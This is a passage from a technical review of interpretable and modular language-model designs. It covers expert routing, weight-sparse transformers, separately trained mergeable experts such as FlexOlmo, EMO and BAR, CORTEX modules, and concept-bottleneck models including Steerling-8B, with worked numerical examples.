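Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that an expert usually serves several unrelated topics. Text covers far more topics than a layer has experts, so some topics must share an expert. Unrelated topics can do so with little interference because they rarely occur together, which is also why features can share neurons in superposition. Load balancing may also lead experts to mix topics. Developers often penalize a router that overuses some experts, and if a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the penalty makes the router spread each topic over many experts.

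To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into features, and took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 features in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, while random sorting would give about 16.6. The experts are thus more coherent than chance but cover many topics; one responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

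They also repeated the labeling procedure of Herbst and colleagues. The labels scored only 0.38 on average for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, but the test was harder. It used 15 active and 85 inactive passages, so always answering "yes" scores 0.26, compared with 0.67 in the original test. The active passages included anything the router had sent to the expert, while the original test used only passages where the expert had a large effect, and a label can fit those while missing most of what the expert does. The researchers' own method describes an expert feature by feature, and its descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60.

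Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. The k-sparse probes measure neurons, and an expert that receives both preprocessor directives and herbs could have a separate neuron for each, so that every neuron has a single meaning even though the expert does not. The labels describe what an expert does when its effect is largest, whereas *RouterInterp* describes when the router selects it. If an expert closes brackets, the router's selections could look scattered because brackets occur in texts on many topics. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by topic or by the operation they need.

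Whether a whole expert is a readable part remains disputed. Herbst and colleagues treat it as one, but that requires the router to send each expert a coherent family of inputs, and the routing data are evidence against this. Mixed inputs also limit what people can do with experts. If a developer wants to remove a model's ability to use Spanish, an expert that often runs on Spanish text is a poor target, because Spanish may be only a small part of what it processes.

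### Designs that aim at readable experts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, one remedy is to use many more. Monet, a 2025 design, has about 262,000 experts built from a much smaller set of parts. Two sets of 512 parts, for example, give 262,144 pairs. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes more readable as the number of experts grows, though they caution that very large numbers of experts can use computation inefficiently. MoE-X, another 2025 design, keeps the activity inside each expert sparse and makes the router favor the experts with the sparsest activity. Both are meant to make experts readable, whereas EMO routes whole documents together so that people can use its experts separately.

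In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) made each expert as small as possible. An expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back, so it amounts to a single neuron. The router represents tokens and experts as directions in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest to the token. The model has 8,192 experts and 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the version.

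Ternovtsii and Bilak examined what the experts do by listing the ten words that each one's output promotes most. For about 15% of the experts, all ten words belonged to one clear category, such as "before, after, prior, earlier". Another 8% turned one kind of item into another, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% absorbed very common tokens and formatting debris. The remaining 65% mixed several meanings to a moderate degree. Ternovtsii and Bilak still call the experts "monosemantic by construction", but this describes only their form, because an expert that writes in a single direction can use that direction for several things.

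When an expert had a clear label, interventions often had the effect the label suggested. Steering the router toward an expert for time words made such words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking one geographic expert made geographic words 23% less likely. But blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Steering also worked with an ordinary router, so the geometric router's main benefit is letting researchers find the right expert without running test prompts first.

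### Weight-sparse transformers

Nearly all the weights inside an ordinary expert are nonzero, so each neuron still reads from the whole hidden state. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of these connections removed. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return, because it still receives updates. With so few connections, a neuron can use only a few entries of the hidden state, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

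The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of the network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They attached a switch to every node, which can be a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads or writes an entry of the hidden state. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value. In a second round of training, they adjusted only the switches, to find the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, or about an 86% probability of the right answer. The circuit consists of these nodes and its edges, the nonzero weights between them.

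The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position. A positive value there makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely. The model could still do its tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits. It did much worse when they froze only the circuits. The circuit for closing strings is not fully separate from the rest of the network, since its four main components have 41 edges and this task uses only nine of them.

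Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list, which needs two. But the average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens and only 0.01 among 200. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size is, because it shows that their explanation holds on new inputs.

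On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out building the most capable models this way. Making the network larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, but they could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also spent about a day reading each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

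To get around the computation that sparse training requires, the researchers tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate the hidden states of one model into those of the other at every layer. They also trained the system so that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. They then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across to a four-layer dense model, whose probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

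With bridges, interpretability is no longer built in, because the dense model makes its predictions without the sparse one. How well the sparse model explains the dense one depends on how closely the two match. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behavior, such as deception, where even a partial explanation could be useful.

### Work on weight sparsity in 2026

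A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on all kinds of text a model had trained on. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to predict those places. If the program is good, restoring the weight only at the places it predicts should undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere except those places should undo little. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it at the predicted places brings the increase down to 0.002, the program accounts for 80% of the effect, which is above the pass mark of 75%.

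In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description that reliably held up on new text, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model. The rates were 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as the second sparse model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such description. The share was higher, about a quarter, among the weights that matter most to the predictions.

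Other researchers have tried milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, up to 90% of them zero, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At 90%, about 42 million weights are nonzero, which is within the range Gao and colleagues had reached. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a small sparse model as a test case for interpretability methods, though the model's limited capacity restricts the concepts it can learn. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still listed size and training cost as the open problems of the approach.

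### Separate channels in the hidden state

A less drastic option is to keep dense weights but restrict where each component can write. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the hidden state into two running totals. Only attention writes to the first, which starts from the input tokens, and only the feed-forward networks write to the second. Kerce and Fox also limited how attention heads exchange information. In the strictest version, each head has its own channel, and in a milder one, the heads mix information through a small table of numbers that people can inspect.

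In a test at 29 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials, fully separate channels raised the loss from 2.42 to 2.62, or 8%, and the milder version raised it by 2.5%. An increase of 0.20 means that the model assigns the correct token about 18% less probability on average, which is a larger effect than the 8% suggests. The baseline also had two streams already. In a separate experiment, splitting the streams raised the loss by about 3%, so the full increase over an ordinary transformer is probably higher than 2.5% to 8%.

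The restriction made some heads more specialized. With separate attention channels, one head picked out the right noun for a pronoun or description in 48% of cases, while in the dense version several heads each did so in 25% to 30% of cases. A more specialized head is easier to find and study. But the model's feed-forward networks still need explaining, and teaching materials are more orderly than the web text that large models train on.

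### Groups of neurons that form without any design

Ordinary networks do seem to divide into parts to some extent, although Simon's argument doesn't predict it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six ordinary models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. The tasks came from language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain.

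For each task, they wrote pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two inputs by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average between tasks from the same domain, and by 3.0% between tasks from different domains. Replacing the activity of one task's top neurons with their activity on the altered input reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This separation between domains was clearest for language and much weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

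Han and colleagues suggest that because of this separation, learning about one domain disturbs the others less. At this coarse level, the networks resemble Simon's nearly decomposable systems. But even within a domain the overlap is small, so there is no single set of neurons for, say, physical reasoning. Knowing which neurons matter for a domain also doesn't explain what they compute.

These groups also lack boundaries that an engineer could use. Neurons for different domains lie side by side in the same layers, and Zhou and colleagues found that in MoEs, the neurons for one subject sit in experts that also serve other subjects. Developers who want experts to match such domains probably have to train for it. According to Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in a 2026 model with experts based on brain networks, and the model kept its reasoning performance while becoming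 easier to interpret and steer.

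## Experts that can be used, added or removed on their own

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, someone who needs only medical answers cannot keep the medical experts and delete the rest without losing accuracy. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, kept only the most relevant quarter of one model's experts for each subject of an exam benchmark, and accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Tokens in the same text use different experts, often according to the type of word, so a single task needs most of the model. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), a pre-registered test on the 218-billion-parameter model Command A+, likewise concluded that the apparent modularity of the model's experts mostly disappears when tested.

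To get experts that work separately, developers can train each expert on a chosen dataset, or train one model on all the data and change the routing so that usable groups of experts form.

### Training separately and merging afterwards

DEMix (2021) gave each domain of the training text, such as news or law, its own feed-forward expert. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) separated the training completely. Its developers copied a seed model, trained each copy on a different domain, and averaged the copies' predictions. In the version that Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, describe, the weight of copy $i$ depends on its loss $L_i$ on the input:

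$$w_i = \frac{e^{-L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j/\tau}}$$

A smaller $\tau$ gives the best copy more influence. With $\tau = 1$ and losses of 2 and 3, two copies get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding or removing a copy adds or removes its domain, but the system has to run several complete models on every token.

Branch-Train-MiX (2024) merges the copies into a single MoE. It uses their feed-forward networks as experts, averages their attention layers, and then trains the whole model on the combined data so that the parts adapt to one another. This last step requires all the data to be in one place. It also lets every dataset influence every expert, so deleting an expert no longer removes a dataset's influence.

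### How FlexOlmo keeps the datasets apart

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does not use joint training. It is meant for organizations, such as hospitals and banks, that have useful text but are not allowed to share it.

The process starts with a public model, a dense network trained on public web text. Each data owner downloads it and places a copy of the feed-forward network beside the original in every layer, which makes a small MoE with two experts. The owner then trains this model on private data but updates only the copy and its part of the router, while the original expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every owner's expert learns to work beside the same frozen network, the experts are compatible even though no two of them are trained together.

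An expert's score is the product of the hidden state and the expert's row in the router matrix. Each owner first sets the new expert's row to the average embedding of 1,000 private documents, where an embedding is a vector that represents a text's content. Training then adjusts this row while the public expert's row stays frozen. To merge the experts, a developer puts them all into one model and stacks their rows into one matrix.

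Each private row has so far competed only with the public row. A news expert may therefore score well on a lot of text that isn't news, and nothing in its training compared it with, say, the code expert. To make the private experts more selective, Shi and colleagues add a negative bias $b_i$ to their scores. Expert $i$ then beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot h + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot h$$

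Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 for a token from a recipe, the news expert 2.2 and the code expert 2.1. Both private experts rank above the public one. Adding a bias of −0.5 to the private experts' scores lowers them to 1.7 and 1.6, so the public expert ranks first.

Owners can also help tune the merged router without sharing anything private. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish private documents from public ones, and uses it to pick the public documents that look most like the private data. The developer then tunes the router on these public documents.

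### What the merged model gains

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with seven datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit posts. No outside data owners took part, so the researchers played that role. The merged model has 37 billion parameters but uses 20 billion of them per token, because it runs four of its eight experts for each token.

FlexOlmo's reported average relative gain over the public model on 31 tasks is 41%, though the average scores, 42.4 and 52.4, differ by only 24%. Much of the gain comes from math, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. Without these two categories, the average rises from 50.8 to 56.7. The best earlier merging method, Branch-Train-Merge with the two best copies, averaged 47.6, so FlexOlmo improved on it by 10.1%. On code, however, FlexOlmo scored lower than both Branch-Train-Merge,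 at 24.0, and the code expert alone, at 21.0, so its merging lost some of that expert's ability.

The frozen public expert matters most for compatibility. In a smaller test with four experts, the merged model averaged 46.7 before any router tuning. When the researchers trained the experts without the public one beside them, the average fell to 38.8, not much better than the public model's 36.9. After router tuning, FlexOlmo, which keeps the datasets apart, reached 47.8. An MoE trained on all four datasets together reached 51.5 but used twice as much computation. With equal computation and half the data, it reached only 46.3.

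Tests by other groups are less favorable to FlexOlmo. In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) merged three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on a different set of commonsense questions. FlexOlmo's method averaged 77.5%, behind Branch-Train-Merge at 79.8% and plain averaging of the weights at 80.5%. The three question sets are very similar, which favors averaging. On three very different image collections, FlexOlmo's method beat both other methods.

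One weakness is that separately trained experts can produce outputs of different sizes. Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DistMoE*, explain the problem by rewriting the layer's output. Because the router weights sum to one, it equals the public expert's output plus a weighted sum of corrections:

$$y = E_{\text{pub}}(h) + \sum_i g_i \,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = E_i(h) - E_{\text{pub}}(h)$$

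If two experts have equal weights, but one makes corrections five times as long, that expert moves the output five times as far. Singha and colleagues add a second training stage in which each owner rescales their expert's corrections to a common standard, using only their own data and some public data. In a vision-language model with a 2.7-billion-parameter language network, this raised accuracy on one test from 75.0% to 80.5%. On four others, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 points.

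### What opting out guarantees

Deleting a dataset's expert and the matching router row withdraws that dataset from FlexOlmo. No other weight was updated on that data, so the remaining model is the one the developers would have built without the owner's participation. Monolithic models have no comparable way to remove data, because any training document may have influenced any weight. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

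The guarantee covers a dataset rather than a subject, so the model can still produce the same facts if another owner's data contains them. Strictly speaking, the guarantee also requires an untuned router. The optional tuning adjusts all the router's rows together, using public documents that the owners chose because they resemble private ones. If an owner leaves, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without that owner.

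Knowing which data an expert learned from is not enough to predict what the model will lose without it. Singha and colleagues trained one expert on each of five image datasets and then deleted them one at a time. Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, rose from 42.7% to 45.2% without the TextVQA expert, but fell to 34.8% without the expert for GQA, a different set of questions.

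### Whether an expert can leak its data

An owner who contributes an expert hands over weights that may have memorized some of the private text. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the math dataset. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the math expert and 1.6% from a dense model trained on the same data. They also extracted 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on the math data, because some openings have only one likely continuation.

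A rate of 0.7% means 70 documents out of 10,000. A textbook publisher might accept that, but a hospital could not. Someone with the weights can also try stronger attacks than this one. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights. *RAPTOR* (2026) adapts private training to MoEs by letting each record update only one expert per layer, the one with the largest total router weight over the record's tokens.

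The router row can leak information too. Jiang and colleagues point out that it starts as the average embedding of the private documents, which reveals roughly what they are about. Their own method includes public documents in the average to obscure this.

### Adding experts to a finished model

FlexOlmo trains its experts on raw text. Turning a model trained this way into an assistant takes further stages, such as fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to these stages in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They used their method, BAR, to add experts for math, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant with 7 billion parameters.

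Training only the experts no longer worked. Tool use requires new tokens for function calls, and when the layers that convert tokens into vectors and back stayed frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 instead of 46.4. Reinforcement learning on math made no progress until the attention layers were also unfrozen. Morrison and colleagues therefore unfroze more of the shared layers at each stage and averaged the resulting versions. They then trained a router on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all domains.

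The merged model averaged 49.1 over seven categories of tests, compared with 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 50.5 for retraining a single model on everything. It is also much easier to maintain. Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained with better data and reinforcement learning, and retrained only the router. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. Retraining the whole model for each new domain requires processing all the earlier domains again, so total training compute grows with the square of the number of domains, whereas with BAR it grows in proportion to that number.

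Unlike FlexOlmo, BAR does not allow experts to be removed cleanly. Its averaged attention layers retain some of the training from every contributing domain, so deleting the math expert leaves part of the math training behind. The router also needs examples from all domains, so BAR suits a single developer better than a group of owners who cannot share data. The experts also depend on one another, and the average score drops to 38.8 when only two of the five are active on each token. Adding the experts also lowered the score for ordinary chat from 48.9 in the original assistant to 38.7.

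### EMO: groups of experts that form in training

EMO, from Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, trains a single model on all the data and needs no domain labels. It relies on documents usually staying on one subject. Training restricts all tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, and different documents can have different pools.

For each token $t$, the router computes a probability $p_t(i)$ for every expert $i$. EMO averages these over the document's $T$ tokens and makes the $d$ experts with the highest averages the pool:

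$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top } d \text{ of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and runs the top $k$ experts for each token as usual. Here is an example with six experts, three tokens, a pool of $d = 3$ and $k = 2$ experts per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
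| Token 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The pool consists of experts 1, 3 and 4. Tokens 1 and 2 keep the experts they would have used without it. Token 3 would have used experts 6 and 3, but expert 6 is outside the pool. Token 3's probabilities for experts 1, 3 and 4 are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, so it uses experts 3 and 4. Those two receive the training updates from token 3, and expert 6 receives none. Over many documents, experts that share a pool learn to handle everything their kind of text requires, including common words.

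If $d$ is fixed, the model works well only with that number of experts. In a trial with $d$ fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, with 32 experts available, but only 33.6% with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore draw a new $d$ at random for each document, from $k$ to the full number of experts.

EMO also computes the load-balancing penalty over a much larger set of documents than the usual small batch. Over a small batch, the penalty spreads each document over many experts, which conflicts with restricting each document to a small pool. Over the larger set, a medical article and a film review can each use a small pool while the experts are still used equally overall.

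### How well EMO's groups work alone

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary MoE with the same architecture and data. Both models have 14 billion parameters in 128 experts and use 1 billion parameters per token. They extracted a group for a subject by running a few sample questions through the model and keeping the experts with the highest average probability in each layer.

With 25% of the experts, EMO's accuracy on MMLU fell by about 1 point, from 42.8% to 41.4%, and with 12.5% it fell by about 3 points, to 39.9%. The ordinary MoE started at 42.4% and lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. The larger loss left it at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

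As a full model, EMO is slightly weaker than the ordinary MoE. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU but 0.8 lower on a set of nine multiple-choice tests, 1.8 lower on free-response questions, and 1.9 lower on grade-school math, where the ordinary model reached only 13.9%. These are small models by current standards, and it is not yet known whether the losses stay small in larger ones.

The averages for the extracted groups leave out MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects. In shorter training runs, EMO's groups did worse in this category than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the abilities are localized, since no small group should cover general knowledge. The savings therefore depend on the user having a narrow task.

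Early results suggest that people could also maintain such a model in parts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but did not perform as well as the group alone. They also applied the pool rule to an ordinary MoE after its main training, for only the final 50 billion tokens. With a quarter of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO and roughly 32% for the unmodified MoE. Developers may therefore be able to make existing models partly modular without retraining them from scratch.

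### Domains chosen by people, and groups that emerge

Wang and colleagues object to human-chosen domains because labels for trillions of tokens are hard to obtain and often ambiguous. An article about hospital statistics could count as medicine, mathematics or news. Fixed domains also make it harder to use the model for a purpose nobody planned for. FlexOlmo's results partly support this objection, since an expert confined to one domain can lose much of its general ability. Its code expert scored 29.5 on MMLU when used alone, compared with 55.9 for the public model it started from.

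EMO's groups correspond to subjects that people recognize. Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts they used and had an AI model describe the clusters. EMO's clusters included health, film and music reviews, and US politics, while the ordinary MoE's included prepositions and definite articles. But someone has to look for these groups after training, and their boundaries are not exact.

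Emergent groups also cannot support FlexOlmo's opt-out. Any document may update experts in many groups, and every document updates the attention layers and the one expert that all tokens share. If a newspaper withdrew its license, deleting the experts most active on news would damage the model's news writing without removing everything it had learned from that newspaper. When permission to use data matters, experts have to be divided by who owns the data. EMO is better suited to running a large model's medical abilities on a small computer.

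### CORTEX: modules inside a dense model

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) combines labels from people with boundaries learned during training, in a dense model with no experts or router. It divides the weights into small groups, such as one attention head or one block of neurons. During training, it distributes each group among a shared module and one specialized module per labeled domain.

The distribution depends on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each domain's examples would make to the weights. If all domains' gradients for a group of weights point in the same direction, the group belongs in the shared module. If one domain's gradient is much longer than the others and points in its own direction, the group belongs in that domain's module. With two domains, the score for the shared module is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, and the score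 for a specialized module is that domain's share of the total gradient length minus the same cosine. For example, if code has a gradient of (3, 0) and law has (0, 1), the cosine is 0, so the shared module scores 0, the code module 0.75 and the law module 0.25. If law's gradient were (1, 0) instead, the cosine would be 1, and the scores would be 1 for shared, −0.25 for code and −0.75 for law.

Meng and colleagues applied CORTEX to the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with six domains, including code, law and biomedicine. On standard tests, it beat the best alternative in nine of twelve comparisons. To test whether the modules were separate, they removed them one at a time by subtracting each module's share of the weights. In the 32-billion-parameter model, removing a module raised the loss by 0.166 on its own domain and by 0.006 on the others. When they assigned the weights to modules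 at random, the increases were 0.030 and 0.010.

Removing a module is precise but has a small effect. A loss increase of 0.166 means the model gives the correct token about 15% less probability on average, so a model without its law module still predicts legal text fairly well. Qwen3 had probably learned a lot about all six domains before CORTEX began to sort its weights, and much of what the domains have in common is in the shared module.

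## Predictions routed through named concepts

CORTEX labels its modules with whole domains such as law or code, which are too broad to explain a single prediction. The units of a concept layer have much narrower labels, such as "fever" or "tenant-landlord law".

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced the basic design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. A network $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept scores $c$, and a function $\psi$ computes the output $y$ from those scores alone:

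$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y$$

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the original version, in which $\psi$ is linear and the output is a weighted sum of the scores. Training requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as the output, and it minimizes two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(\psi(\phi(x)), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\phi(x), c)$$

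The prediction loss is small when the output is right, and the concept loss is small when the scores match the concept labels. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count.

Suppose a clinic's model reads patients' messages and scores three findings from 0 to 1. For one message, it gives 0.9 for fever, 0.8 for shortness of breath and 0.1 for injury, and computes the urgency as

$$2 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.1 = 5.1$$

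Patients with an urgency above 4 get a same-day appointment. A nurse rereads the message and sees that the patient was short of breath last week but has recovered. Setting the score for shortness of breath to 0 lowers the urgency to 1.9 without retraining.

### Leakage and side channels

A score can carry more information than its label describes. Suppose older patients need appointments more often, but age is not on the list of findings. Training can then lower the prediction loss by giving feverish older patients 0.95 for fever and feverish younger ones 0.85. Both scores are near 1, so the concept loss stays low and the nurse reads both as "fever". Age now affects the urgency, but nothing on the list shows it. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021.

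Madsen and colleagues point out that, even with leakage, the weighted sum still predicts exactly how an edit will change the output. However, the label doesn't fully describe what the edit removes. If the nurse changes the fever score from 0.95 to 0, this also removes the information about age hidden in that score.

Koh and colleagues could avoid this by training $\psi$ separately from $\phi$, on the true concept labels instead of $\phi$'s scores. These labels are all zeros and ones, so $\psi$ cannot learn to use the decimals in $\phi$'s scores. But the model loses accuracy whenever the list of concepts omits something relevant, such as age.

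In their survey of built-in interpretability, Gao and colleagues describe two ways to recover the accuracy. One is to add a side channel, an unlabeled vector that $\psi$ receives along with the concept scores. This vector can carry the patient's age, but if it also carries shortness of breath, the nurse's correction changes the urgency less than it should. The other is to represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, which preserves more nuance but leaves more room for leakage.

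### Steps towards language models

A triage tool may need a few dozen concepts, whereas a language model writes about almost everything. Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoid the need for a list. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed sense vectors, such as one for "bank" as a business and one for "bank" as the side of a river. The model adds up the sense vectors of the words in the text, using non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ that depend on the context. The score of a possible next word $y$ is therefore

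$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i \cdot W_y$$

where $v_i$ is a sense vector and $W_y$ is the output vector of the word $y$. Anyone can read off how much each sense contributed, and an edit to a sense vector applies wherever the word occurs. But nobody names the senses beforehand, and the context weights come from an ordinary transformer that remains hard to read.

CB-LLM (Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses named concepts along with a side channel. Its developers used adversarial training to keep the concepts out of the side channel. A second network is trained to detect the concepts there, and the model is trained to prevent this. The concepts are specific to particular tasks, and those for a collection of news articles include categories as broad as "sport" and "business".

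### A library of 33,732 labels

Steerling-8B is a general language model with 8 billion parameters that routes its predictions through named concepts. Its developer, Guide Labs, raised $9.3 million in seed funding to bring interpretable models to market. The company had published the weights by March 2026 and released the full technical paper in August.

No suitable set of concept labels existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one with a system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model write tags for each chunk, which gave 14 million different tags. They grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.

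The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. Almost all describe subject matter, and 38% fall under science. About 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment.

A smaller model then assigned these labels to 11 billion chunks, totaling 1.5 trillion tokens. The labels are imprecise. On new text, an AI judge gave them an average score of 2.94 on a five-point scale, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Each label also covers a whole chunk, so it doesn't show which words express the concept.

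### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that writes by filling in a block of 64 masked positions in any order. Its concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the matrix that converts the hidden state into a score for each token.

Two small networks read the hidden state $h$. One computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 known concepts, which have labels from Atlas. The other does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training and which start without labels. Every concept also has a vector. Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding up the results gives a known part $\hat{k}$ and an unknown part $\hat{u}$, and whatever is left of the hidden state is the residual $\varepsilon$:

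$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The final matrix is linear, so the score of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones, so at most 160 concepts and the residual make up each score.

This decomposition is exact, but exactness alone proves little. Because the residual is defined as whatever is left over, the equation would hold for any concept vectors, including useless ones. The concepts matter only because of how Madsen and colleagues trained the model. A concept loss matches the activations to the Atlas labels. For a whole chunk, it uses the probability that the concept appears at one or more tokens:

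$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

For example, activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens give 0.8. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, and an independence loss discourages overlap between them. Training also deletes the residual at random, at a rate that rises from 10% to 30%, so the model cannot rely on it completely.

### A worked example

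Suppose the model has to fill the gap in "the club's late ___" and chooses between "goal" and "offer". The hidden state is (2.5, 1.5), and three concepts are active:

- "football", a known concept with the vector (2, 0) and activation 0.9
- "business negotiation", a known concept with the vector (0, 2) and activation 0.3
- an unknown concept with the vector (1, 1) and activation 0.5

Together they add up to (2.3, 1.1), which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.4). If the output vectors are (1, 0.5) for "goal" and (0.2, 1) for "offer", football contributes $0.9 \times (2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.5) = 1.80$ to "goal". The other contributions follow in the same way:

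| | Score for "goal" | Score for "offer" |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| Business negotiation | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Unknown concept | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Residual | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Total | 3.25 | 2.00 |

With only these two candidates, the softmax function gives "goal" a probability of 78%. Setting football to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the scores to 1.45 and 1.64, and the probability of "goal" drops to 45%.

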